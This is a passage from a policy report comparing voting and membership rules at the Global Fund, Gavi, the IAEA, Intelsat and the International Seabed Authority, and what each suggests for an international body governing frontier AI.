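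### Whether the votes have changed decisions

Both boards prefer to decide by consensus, so there is often no recorded vote that could be used to measure a member's influence. There also appears to be no equivalent of Jongen and Scholte's ICANN interviews for community representatives on either board. The evidence comes from a few individual decisions.

In February 2026, the Global Fund's board set aside $260 million for Catalytic Investments in 2026–2028, which pay for work that ordinary country grants tend to miss. Some of this money supports advocacy for the groups most at risk, often under the label of human rights, which the US administration dislikes. The decision passed, although *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* (Djoko Kamgain, 2026) reports from anonymous sources that the United States did not approve it.

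Community groups got something they wanted over the objection of the United States, a very powerful donor. The voting rule helped because no single donor could block the decision. But the community groups' own votes cannot have been enough to pass it. If the decision went to a vote with everyone present, at least seven of the ten members on the donor side supported it. The case is better evidence that other donors were willing to disagree with the United States than that the community vote was decisive.

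In another case, in July 2026, the Global Fund's staff proposed a new way of evaluating the Fund's work. Board members from many constituencies worried that it would weaken the independence and quality of evaluations. The Developing Country NGO Delegation objected that the proposal largely ignored the panel of independent experts that reviews funding requests. The board took no decision, and the staff agreed to revise the proposal. Civil society contributed to that result, as did governments with the same concern.

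The clearest documented change at Gavi is the 2012 decision on commercially sensitive matters, which reduced the role of a non-state group. Gavi's new strategy favours recipient governments. It gives countries more freedom to choose their vaccine priorities, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF*. Developing countries, which have five votes, had reason to want this, but it also suited an organisation with less money and fewer staff. Neither decision is evidence that the civil society member's vote changed anything.

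A broad board does not guarantee careful oversight. Aidspan's *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board* (2014) says that giving charities a full voting role was innovative and admired when the Fund began. But it also calls the board's routine work "consistently inadequate" and suggests that better work before 2011 might have prevented that year's crisis, which came while investigators were examining the misuse of grants.

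Both boards are now reconsidering their membership. Some developing-country members of the Global Fund's board want its seats to reflect more closely which countries suffer most from the three diseases. A report by Gavi (2026) on its Governance Committee describes plans for an outside evaluation of the board, including how to strengthen the participation of countries that Gavi supports.

### Donors' influence through replenishment

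The Global Fund raises most of its money in replenishments, which are fundraising rounds held about every three years. Each donor decides how much to pledge, and a board vote cannot make a donor pay.

Shortfalls in donor funding helped lead the Global Fund to cancel a funding round in 2011 (Ratevosian 2026, *Ten Questions Shaping the Global Fund's Future*). The cuts of 2025 and 2026 have had wider effects. By July 2026 the Fund had $12.68 billion for its new grant cycle, about 70% of its estimated need of $18 billion. It has told 35 countries that this cycle's grants for at least one of the three diseases will be their last. Grants to twelve countries are expected to end in the next cycle. The staff also had to close a $130 million gap in the operating budget.

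Patients have already lost services. Ratevosian reports that countries supported by the Fund largely protected HIV treatment, but that the number of people taking preventive HIV medicine fell from 1.4 million in 2024 to 1.1 million in 2025. The community member could vote on how to divide the smaller budget but not on its size. In February 2026 the board approved some priorities for Catalytic Investments but labelled them "unfunded".

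Donors kept their ten votes throughout, because the division between the two groups does not depend on how much either side contributes. Contributions matter more to how donors divide seats among themselves. In a 2017 decision recorded in *Board Decisions*, the Global Fund's board asked the donor group for a process to bring in new public donors whose pledges exceed a threshold in two consecutive replenishments. Donors can also restrict how the Fund uses their contributions, which gives them some control over spending before the board votes on it.

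Aidspan's *54th Global Fund Board meeting* (2026) warns that falling aid and American pressure could shift risk onto African countries and weaken community programmes. That would be a serious harm, but it is not clearly capture. When donors give less, the Fund has to do less, though its remaining work may still serve its purpose. Restrictions that steer money away from the people most at risk would be stronger evidence of capture.

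Voting rights give implementers a say in who runs the Fund. The board chooses the executive director, and four implementers can block a candidate if consensus fails. In October 2026 the board appointed Mark Dybul, who had held the job before (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*). By contrast, borrowers at the IMF have never obtained a managing director from outside Europe.

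At Gavi, a donor that does not pledge can lose its vote. The United States had one of the five donor seats in 2025, but Gavi later removed its representative from the list of board members. Devex's *US loses Gavi board seat after withholding funding* quotes a spokesperson explaining that donors allocate their seats according to financial commitments and that the United States had not yet pledged. The US government has announced that it intends to release $600 million that Congress had approved for 2025 and 2026, which Gavi welcomed.

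The United States still had influence over Gavi after losing its board seat, because Gavi still needed its money. Gavi cut its headcount by 33% and reduced its support for WHO and UNICEF, although both have votes on its board. In November 2026, *Gavi at Crossroads* (Patnaik, 2026) still described a funding crisis.

### From giving money to restricting conduct

Countries and charities have an obvious reason to cooperate with a body that offers them money. A body that restricts frontier AI would instead ask developers and their governments to give something up, so the same voting rule would have a different effect.

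When the Global Fund's board cannot agree on a grant, the money is not paid out, and the people who need it go without. If an AI body could not agree on a restriction, developers could carry on as before. If developers and their home governments made up one of two groups of ten, any four of them could block restrictions on the conduct that the body was meant to control. The Fund's special rule for refusing money suggests a way around this problem. An AI body could require a licence for certain activities and refuse it unless enough members of both groups approved.

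Gavi's treatment of non-paying donors would work badly in an AI body. A fund can reasonably take a vote away from a donor that stops contributing, and the donor loses some influence over how others spend their money. But expelling a state that refuses to restrain its developers might free it from the rules that matter most. The state's refusal would also do more damage than a missed pledge, which other donors can partly cover, because other states cannot restrain its developers for it.

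The industry seats are also a limited precedent for AI. Under Gavi's statutes, board decisions do not bind the organisations that supply its members. Vaccine makers vote on what Gavi will buy, whereas AI developers would be voting on what they themselves may build. The separation of decisions carries over best. Developers could advise on technical standards, while a committee that excludes them could decide individual cases and see confidential information from competing developers.

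The community seat would be harder for an AI body to copy. People with HIV, tuberculosis or malaria have established organisations, and they can describe problems with a clinic or medicine that a minister may never encounter. AI affects workers, children, patients and many others whose interests conflict, and no single organisation represents them. The body would have to decide which groups deserve seats, or use another method, such as choosing citizens by lot.

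## The International Atomic Energy Agency: seats for technically advanced states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Proposals for an international AI body cite it more often than any other precedent. Unlike the health funds, it asks members to accept limits on their own conduct. Only states can join, and those most advanced in nuclear technology get seats on its Board without being elected.

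The IAEA's safeguards are its inspections and the records that states must keep for them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty.

### Thirty-five governors with one vote each

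The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the agency's important decisions. Each year, under the Statute, the outgoing Board designates for seats the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing uranium. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas, and the Board adds the most advanced member state from any area not represented among the ten. In practice, this gives 13 designated members.

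The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Latin America always has at least five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa at least four each, and Eastern Europe at least three. The rest go to Asia and the Middle East, though Africa can also compete for one of them. Elected members must step down after one term, while designated members can be designated again every year.

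Each governor has one vote. The Board sets the size of the budget by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting and decides almost everything else by simple majority, including whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. Unlike at the Global Fund, an abstention does not count against a motion. If all 35 governors vote yes or no, 18 can find a state in non-compliance and 12 can block a budget. The designated members could therefore together block a budget but not a finding of non-compliance.

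The General Conference meets once a year and has less power than its size suggests. It can discuss any subject and make recommendations. It can approve the budget or send it back to the Board, but it cannot write its own. It can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote, but only if the Board recommends it. The Conference must approve reports to the United Nations, but the Statute exempts reports of non-compliance, so it has no part in those findings.

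The Board appoints the Director General for four years with the Conference's approval. The Director General hires the staff, including the inspectors, and works under the Board's control. But neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from any government.

### How advanced states secured their seats

In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew (2026) reconstructs the negotiations from the agency's archives. An American draft of 1955 proposed a Board of 16, with ten members designated for their nuclear material or technical help and six elected. Twelve states negotiated over it in Washington the next year. Burma feared a monopoly, and India's delegate predicted "a colonial situation" if a few industrial countries dominated the Board. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, replied that there would be no agency without the producers.

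The agreed Board had 23 members. Ten held designated seats as the most technically advanced states, globally or in their areas, and three held them as producers or providers of assistance. The Conference elected the other ten. Designated members therefore began with 13 of the 23 votes.

Mayhew's history offers only indirect evidence of why advanced states accepted equal votes. One likely reason is that they gained lasting seats. In 1969 the United States said the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". Another likely reason is that the new agency had little power over them. It could inspect only projects it assisted or arrangements whose parties requested inspection, and the NPT later exempted the five nuclear-weapon states from compulsory safeguards. Sanctions would require action by the UN Security Council, where those five states now hold vetoes.

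A state gives up little by accepting an equal vote in a body that cannot restrain it. The leading members of an AI body would give up much more by accepting equal votes if that body could stop their developers.

As the Board grew, designated members' share of the votes fell from 57% in 1957 to 37% today. They gave up their majority but can still block a budget. When members discussed enlarging the Board again in 1985, Belgium argued that no proposal could succeed unless it kept a "blocking third".

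### Changing who sits on the Board

When China, a nuclear power, joined the Agency in 1984, the Board recommended an extra designated seat without any discussion, and the Conference approved it the same year. China has sat on the Board ever since, although the amendment adding the seat did not formally take effect until 1990.

States outside the advanced group have waited much longer for seats. In 1961 the Conference voted to add seats for Africa and the Middle East, but at the same session it elected no state from that area. African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states asked for more seats in 1977. After 22 years of talks, the Conference approved a Board of 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members, but the amendment is still not in force.

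Two-thirds of all member states must accept the amendment. By 2025, 68 had done so and 120 were needed, up from 96 in 2007 because new members had joined. Eight states accepted it between 2017 and 2025. At that pace, the remaining 52 acceptances would take until 2077, even if no more states joined the agency.

The amendment also requires members to agree, by a 90% vote, on a list that assigns every state to an area. No such list exists, partly because Arab states have refused to share an area with Israel. Twelve states still belong to no area and cannot win an elected seat. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent about thirty years trying to join an area group before the Far East group admitted it in 2025.

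Members have never agreed on how to measure technical advancement. In 1988 a working group tried six ways of allocating seats, including by population, nuclear power, research capability and financial contributions. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. In the 1990s another group broadly agreed on a set of indicators but not on how to weigh them. The choice therefore stays with the outgoing Board, whose designated members help to judge their own claims to a seat. Iran has complained of "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

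Yearly designation could still suit AI better than the IMF's quota reviews. If a country fell behind, the Board could replace it at the next designation without amending a treaty. The IAEA has rarely replaced a sitting member this way, so an AI body would probably need published measures of how advanced each country is, and someone other than the sitting members to apply them.

### Iran and the route to the Security Council

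Under the Statute, inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it tells the state to correct the violation and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance to the state, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

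The process worked fairly quickly the first time. In September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, with Russia and China abstaining. A little over four months later it voted to report Iran to the Security Council, this time with both countries' support. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and then, in December 2006, imposed sanctions. A 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers suspended the sanctions, but the United States later withdrew from the deal.

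The second case began with traces of uranium at sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA began investigating them in 2018, and the Board demanded an explanation in June 2024, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. On 31 May 2025 the agency sent members a critical report. The resolution that followed cited Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material (quoted in MyJoyOnline). The Board adopted it on 12 June by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Iran announced a new enrichment site the same day.

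Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in. Neither the Board nor the Security Council had authorised the attack. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency and has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. In November 2025 the Board demanded full compliance and information about Iran's enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The United States and Iran have been at war since February 2026. In June the Board repeated its demand and excluded Venezuela from the vote (Oman Observer, *IAEA board passes resolution*, 2026).

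The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding. The Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance but sets no deadline, and according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, the report needed its own resolution. A majority could therefore find a violation and postpone reporting it.

| Board vote | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstaining |
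|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finds non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2024 | Demands an explanation of uranium traces | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| June 2025 | Finds non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demands information on enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Demands a declaration of stocks and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
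| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

All seven resolutions would have passed even if every abstaining state had voted no. But if approval had required two-thirds of the Board's full membership, or 24 votes, only the February 2006 resolution would have passed.

The Security Council discussed the new report on 27 October, seven weeks after the vote. Director General Rafael Grossi urged Iran to grant access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto sanctions. Three weeks later, Grossi told the Board that his inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the past quarter, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains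 unaccounted for.

### What the veto can and cannot stop

The Security Council has fifteen members, and any decision needs nine votes. A substantive decision fails if a permanent member votes against it, but a procedural decision can't be vetoed.

Two votes in 2026 show how much this distinction matters. In March, Russia and China tried to stop the Security Council from discussing how to enforce sanctions on Iran. They lost 11 to 2, with two abstentions, and the meeting went ahead (The Nation Thailand, *US clashes with China and Russia at UN over Iran nuclear issue*, 2026). On 17 September, the Council voted on keeping a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. The count was the same, but Russia's and China's votes against were now vetoes, so the proposal failed (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

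The sanctions had come back a year earlier through a "snapback" procedure in the Council resolution endorsing the 2015 deal. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. This reverses the default, as the WTO does for panel rulings.

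Britain, France and Germany used the procedure. Britain told the Security Council that the process was complete on 28 September 2025 and that six earlier resolutions were back in force (UN meeting transcript, *Non-proliferation*). Russia and China deny that the snapback took effect. They have not been able to cancel the sanctions, but the committee that should oversee the sanctions is largely unable to act and has no chair, according to The National (2026).

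So the 2015 resolution protected the decision from a veto but not the work of carrying it out. An AI body could keep a suspension in force unless members voted to lift it, but it would also need inspectors and money that a member that lost the vote could not later block.

### Inspectors and the politics of a finding

The Statute separates technical findings from political decisions. Inspectors establish what happened at a site, and governments decide whether it amounts to non-compliance and how to respond. A government can vote against acting on a report, but it cannot lawfully tell the inspectors what to write.

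The separation has limits. The Board chooses the Director General and controls the budget, so it could punish an unwelcome report later. Governments also choose when to act on a report. The fifteen-month wait before the 2026 referral was a political choice, because Iran's failure to explain the uranium traces had been on record the whole time.

Russia, China and Iran said that the September 2026 resolution risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Soviet Union made a similar charge in 1961, when it complained that Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority" and argued for a Board divided equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral states.

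Alliances affect the votes. The United States, Britain, France and Germany have backed every resolution on Iran since 2024, and Russia and China have opposed every one. But other governments seem to have responded to events. Support rose from 19 to 21 to 23 states over the last three votes, as Iran continued to keep inspectors out. The same states were on the Board for all three votes, because its membership changes only after the General Conference each September.

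The stronger complaint is that Board members can have conflicts of interest. The United States sponsored and voted for the 2026 referral while it was at war with Iran and after it had bombed some of the sites in question. The Statute has no recusal rule like the one that keeps vaccine makers out of Gavi's pricing decisions. Iran also argues that whatever inspectors learn will reach the United States through its Board seat and could guide further attacks. The Statute forbids the agency's staff from disclosing confidential information, but it places no similar duty on the governments that receive their reports. Rival AI powers on an inspectorate's board would have the same reason to hide their data centres from each other.

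Many states also object that countries with nuclear weapons judge countries without them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does impose unequal duties, and all five recognised nuclear-weapon states sit on the Board. However, they do not vote together, and have split three to two on Iran since 2024.

The evidence of capture is mixed. The designation rule favours technically advanced states, and those states have kept that advantage for almost seventy years. It is harder to show that they have turned the Board's decisions away from its purpose. The 13 designated members need at least five others to win a vote when all 35 take part, and each finding against Iran followed a report by the agency's staff. One country's case also cannot show whether the Board would have been as strict with an ally of its leading members. The studies of IMF lending are much better evidence because they compared many borrowers.

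States have kept joining despite their complaints. Membership grew from about 144 in 2007 to about 180 in 2025, judging by the rising number of acceptances needed for the 1999 amendment. This suggests that most governments accept the agency's authority, though many also want its technical help.

Firms, unions and civil society groups have no votes, and a company that runs a reactor deals with the agency through its government. This prevents suppliers from voting on their own inspections, but their interests can still influence the agency. Belgium was defending its mining industry when it asked for a producer's seat in 1956, and the agency's founding purpose includes expanding the use of atomic energy. People who live near a reactor are represented only by their government, which may also own the reactor.

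### Countable uranium and private AI

Safeguards depend heavily on the fact that inspectors can measure nuclear material. For a given period, they can compare what a plant should contain with what it does contain:

Missing material = opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 80 kg left. If inspectors find 77 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 3 kg. Undeclared material can also leave traces, and the second Iranian case began with such traces. The method fails when inspectors lose access, as they did in Iran, because they can no longer rely on their last count.

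AI chips can be counted too, and large data centres are hard to hide. But counting chips does not show what they are computing, and better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same hardware. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original. Inspectors would therefore need to examine AI developers' records, test their models and interview their staff, as well as count equipment.

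Interpreting such evidence takes more judgement than weighing uranium. Competent inspectors may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, which would make it easier for governments to dismiss a finding as political. An AI body would have to agree on tests and limits before any developer came under suspicion.

When the IAEA finds a violation, it holds a government responsible, and that government usually owns or closely controls the site. Companies own most of the leading AI models, so a government that joined an AI body would need laws that let inspectors into those companies. It could break its commitments in bad faith, or because it could not make the companies comply.

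The designation rule would also work badly for AI. American and Chinese developers build most of the leading models, so ten seats for the "most advanced" states would give most of the votes to countries far behind the frontier. The United States and China would have one seat each and could easily lose a vote on restricting their own companies, a risk the nuclear powers never had to accept.

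## Intelsat and the International Seabed Authority: bringing in a leading power

A body governing frontier AI could do little without the United States, but the United States might not join one where it could be outvoted. It has faced a similar choice twice. In 1964 it founded Intelsat, a consortium that built and owned a global system of communications satellites, and shared control of it with its allies. It has never joined the International Seabed Authority, which since 1994 has regulated mining on the seabed beyond national waters.

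### The 1964 bargain

The United States could have built the satellite system alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable humans at nearly all economically useful mental work.) The Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, raised $200 million from investors and had ordered the first satellite before the international agreement existed. Comsat was privately owned, but a 1962 law required it to set up a global system together with organisations from other countries (COMSAT, 1978).

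The US government wanted partners mainly for political reasons. It was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it hoped to gain influence by serving developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a monopoly that served only rich countries. The government also needed other countries to build ground stations, or let Americans build them, because a satellite link requires a station at each end. European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system, but their technology was too far behind, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get.

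*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) lists 19 founding members. Each had a quota, a percentage that set its payments, its share of ownership and its votes on the governing committee. The founders estimated quotas from telephone traffic, counting international calls and domestic calls over more than 2,000 km. Including domestic calls raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

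The United States received 61.0 of the 100 votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. (Forethought gives the United States 60.1, but the founders' quotas add up to 100 only with the treaty's figure of 61.0.) Members tried to agree unanimously and usually did. If they failed, ordinary matters were decided by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could win alone once enough other members were present for a quorum.

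Fourteen kinds of decision, including satellite design, budgets, large contracts, launches and new members' quotas, were harder to pass. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, for a total of at least 73.5. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for the designs, budgets, contracts and launches needed to get the system working.

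| Members in favour | Votes | First 60 days (73.5 needed) | After 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
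| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

As at the IMF, the voting arithmetic gave the United States an unwritten veto. Canada, Australia and Japan held exactly 8.5 votes between them, so the United States needed some European support for the first 60 days but could then proceed without it if all three agreed. Europe could delay a satellite by two months, but could stop it only by winning over at least one of those three countries.

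New members could take up to 17% of the votes, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion. At that limit the United States would hold 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6%, so it would keep its majority. Europe could lose its power to delay major decisions, because once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4% of the votes, they could join the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan to pass one over the objections of every European founder.

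Comsat cast the American votes and also managed the system. It recommended designs, prepared budgets, chose contractors and ran the satellites, so the largest owner worked for a committee in which it held most of the votes. The fourteen-item list limited this conflict of interest, because Comsat needed other members' support for its management fee and for any contract above $500,000.

Besides votes, the smaller members earned a return on their investment and could use inventions from jointly funded work in the system without paying royalties. When bids were equally good, Comsat had to try to spread contracts among members in proportion to their quotas.

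The agreement took effect on the day it opened for signature, because it needed only two governments to sign without reservation. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

### Votes that followed use

The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The 1964 agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, which members hoped to have in force by January 1970. The conference opened in February 1969, negotiators settled the text in May 1971, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973.

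The United States could have kept its majority by refusing to settle, because no clause ended the interim agreement if the talks failed. A similar position has helped it preserve its veto at the IMF for decades, but in Intelsat it gave up both its majority and its veto. Forethought reports that American officials had expected the permanent terms to be less favourable. The success of the interim arrangements probably also made the loss easier to accept, since the system already covered the world when the hardest bargaining began.

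The permanent agreement of INTELSAT (1971) divided decisions among three bodies.

| Body | Who voted | Votes | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One each | General policy, treaty amendments, complaints from governments |
| Meeting of Signatories | Investors (governments or the telecoms bodies they chose) | One each | General rules on charges, capacity and access |
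| Board of Governors | Larger investors and groups of smaller ones | Weighted by use | Satellites, budgets, contracts and the charges themselves |

The two bodies whose members had equal votes decided substantive matters by a two-thirds majority. Changing the treaty took more than a vote of the Assembly. According to Forethought, it required either two-thirds of the states with two-thirds of the investment, or 85% of the states regardless of investment. The Assembly was formally the principal body, but on general policy it could do little more than make recommendations to the other bodies, and the investors ran the business through the Board.

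Each member's investment share equalled its share of all use of Intelsat's satellites, with a small minimum for members that used them little or not at all. Its votes on the Board were based on the part of that share that came from public services, mainly international ones. Each year the Meeting of Signatories adjusted the minimum share needed for a seat to keep the number of governors at about 20. Groups of at least five small investors from the same region could claim up to five more seats in total, however little they had invested.

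No governor on Intelsat's board could cast more than 40% of the votes. If an investor was entitled to 50% on a board of 25, the other 24 governors split the extra 10 points equally, so each gained about 0.4 points regardless of its own share.

A substantive decision passed if it was supported either by at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or by all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. A member with 40% of the votes could block the first route alone, but needed three other governors to withhold support to block the second. The United States therefore lost its veto, but the smaller members could outvote it only if they were nearly unanimous.

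The American share fell in stages, from 61.0% at the start to a guaranteed minimum of about 50.6% under the interim rules and a maximum of 40% from 1973. After that, Intelsat's shares depended on traffic, so unlike IMF quotas they changed without a new bargain each time. If American use had doubled from 40 units to 80 while everyone else's tripled from 60 to 180, the American share would have fallen to 31%, too little to block the weighted route alone.

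Basing votes on use suited Intelsat because the members that used the satellites most also had the most to lose from bad service or high charges. It would be less suitable for a body that restricts AI, because countries could gain votes by using more of the technology the body was supposed to limit.

### Companies that voted for countries

Each government could sign the investment agreement itself or choose a telecoms organisation, public or private, to sign instead. The United States chose Comsat, Japan chose the company Kokusai Denshin Denwa, and several European countries chose their post offices.

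Each country in Intelsat had only one investor, which cast all of the country's votes on the Board, whereas employers at the ILO can vote against their own government. National law governed relations between the government and the investor, so each country could decide how closely to control it. The board of Comsat, the US investor, had six directors representing the telecoms carriers, six representing its public shareholders and three appointed by the President.

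This arrangement put the organisation that paid for satellites in charge of decisions about them, while governments decided questions of state policy in the Assembly. It worked for companies that were buying a shared service. But if the United States chose a single AI developer to vote on safety restrictions, that developer could vote on its rivals' projects as well as its own, and the other American developers would have no vote.

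### Intersputnik and the end of the treaty body

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, where votes based on telephone traffic would probably have given it little influence. In 1971 it launched a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with one vote for each member government. The *Establishment Agreement* describes Intersputnik as an "open international organization", but Intersputnik remained tiny compared with Intelsat.

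Intersputnik's equal votes evidently did not draw many countries away from Intelsat. Intelsat had covered the world for two years by then, and a telephone network becomes more useful as more countries join it. Governments may well have preferred Intersputnik's voting rule and still chosen Intelsat's service.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Its members then found alternatives in domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The treaty required Intelsat to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service, so when competition in rich countries forced prices down, poorer countries paid less too. This rule gave rich countries less reason to support the organisation.

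The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American political motive for supporting Intelsat. Members privatised it in 2001. Its voting rules had adapted to shifts in traffic among the members but could not keep them interested once they had alternatives.

### The Seabed Authority's chambers

Governments wrote rules for seabed mining long before anyone could mine there commercially. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, treats the minerals of the international seabed as the common heritage of mankind. It created the International Seabed Authority to license miners and share the proceeds among its members.

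President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the Convention. His administration objected that it limited production, made companies transfer technology and could bind the United States to later amendments without its consent. The administration also wanted a larger say in the Authority's decisions. A second agreement, adopted in 1994, rewrote the mining rules to meet these objections.

The Authority's 172 member states each have one vote in its Assembly. A Council of 36 members, also with one vote each, sets most of the rules and decides on mining contracts. The 1994 agreement divided the Council into chambers for voting. A substantive decision normally needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and it fails if a majority of any one chamber opposes it.

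| Chamber | Seats | Votes that block if all members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the minerals from mines on land | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states among the other 24 Council members | Up to 24 | More than half |

Six of those other 24 seats go to developing states with special interests, such as landlocked countries, and 18 spread membership across the world's regions. (Forethought lists all 24 as developing states, but some of the regional seats go to industrialised countries, which vote without belonging to a chamber.)

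Three members of a four-seat chamber can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members support, though a two-two tie does not block it. If each member independently had a 30% chance of opposing a measure, at least one of the three small chambers would block it 23% of the time. The chambers protect exporters, who would lose sales to seabed mines, and consumers, who want cheap metal, from each other.

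Different rules cover some of the most important decisions. The Council needs consensus to adopt mining regulations or to recommend how members should share the proceeds, so a single member can block either. Mining applications, however, are hard to refuse once the Authority's expert commission recommends them. The Council approves a recommended plan unless two-thirds of its members, including a majority of each chamber, vote to reject it, so any two members of a four-seat chamber can save the plan.

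### What the 1994 agreement offered the United States

The 1994 agreement dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology. It also ended members' duty to finance the Authority's own mining company and set aside the procedure that could have imposed amendments on states that had not accepted them.

The United States also gained strong protection in how the Authority makes decisions. The agreement reserves a seat in the consumers' chamber for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force in November 1994, if that state wants it. The United States therefore holds this claim and would keep it even if another economy became larger. The five largest contributors to the Authority's budget also receive seats on its Finance Committee, which decides matters of substance by consensus. The Council and Assembly must base their financial decisions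 on the committee's recommendations.

Forethought tentatively attributes the United States' absence from the Seabed Authority to the lack of weighted voting. The treaty texts and later history do not support this explanation well. The United States would have had one of 36 votes on the Authority's Council, and it would have needed two allies to block an ordinary decision through its chamber. But it could have blocked decisions on mining rules, benefit-sharing and finance by itself, because they require consensus. In those areas, its single vote would have been as effective as its veto over IMF quotas.

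The US government accepted this bargain. It signed the 1994 agreement that July, and President Bill Clinton sent the agreement and the Convention to the Senate in October. The United States took part in the Authority as a provisional member until 1998. Treaties, however, need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee endorsed the Convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it.

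Opponents in the Senate objected to giving an international body authority over American companies and a share of their revenue. They argued that the United States already enjoyed most of the Convention's benefits, such as freedom of navigation, without joining. Some also disliked the Authority's voting rules. Weighted votes might have won over a few senators, but would not have answered the objection to paying or obeying the Authority at all.

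Voting helps explain why Reagan rejected the 1982 text, but it is a poor explanation of why the United States stayed out after 1994. As with the IMF's 2010 reform, negotiators satisfied the American administration but then needed approval from legislators, who had less reason to agree.

### An unfinished mining code and American permits

The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts but still has no code for commercial mining. In 2021 Nauru triggered a clause in the 1994 agreement that gave the Council two years to finish the code, and the Council missed the deadline. More than 40 governments now oppose mining in international waters until scientists know more about its environmental risks, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for the same position.

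In July 2026 the Council delayed the rules again and extended a disputed exploration contract (Eco-Business, *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*). The Assembly then met for five days and also ended without agreement (wallstreetONLINE, *Staaten einigen sich nicht auf Regeln*, 2026). The code needs consensus, so the chambers did not cause this deadlock. Governments that want a moratorium may count the delay as a success, but those that want enforceable environmental standards before mining starts have less reason to be pleased.

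The United States has meanwhile revived its own law on seabed mining, which Congress passed in 1980 in anticipation of an international system. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the government's authority under the law as dormant until 2025. That April, President Donald Trump issued an executive order to expand offshore mineral exploration. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the law, began to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. NOAA said the old two-step procedure reflected the undeveloped technology of the time.

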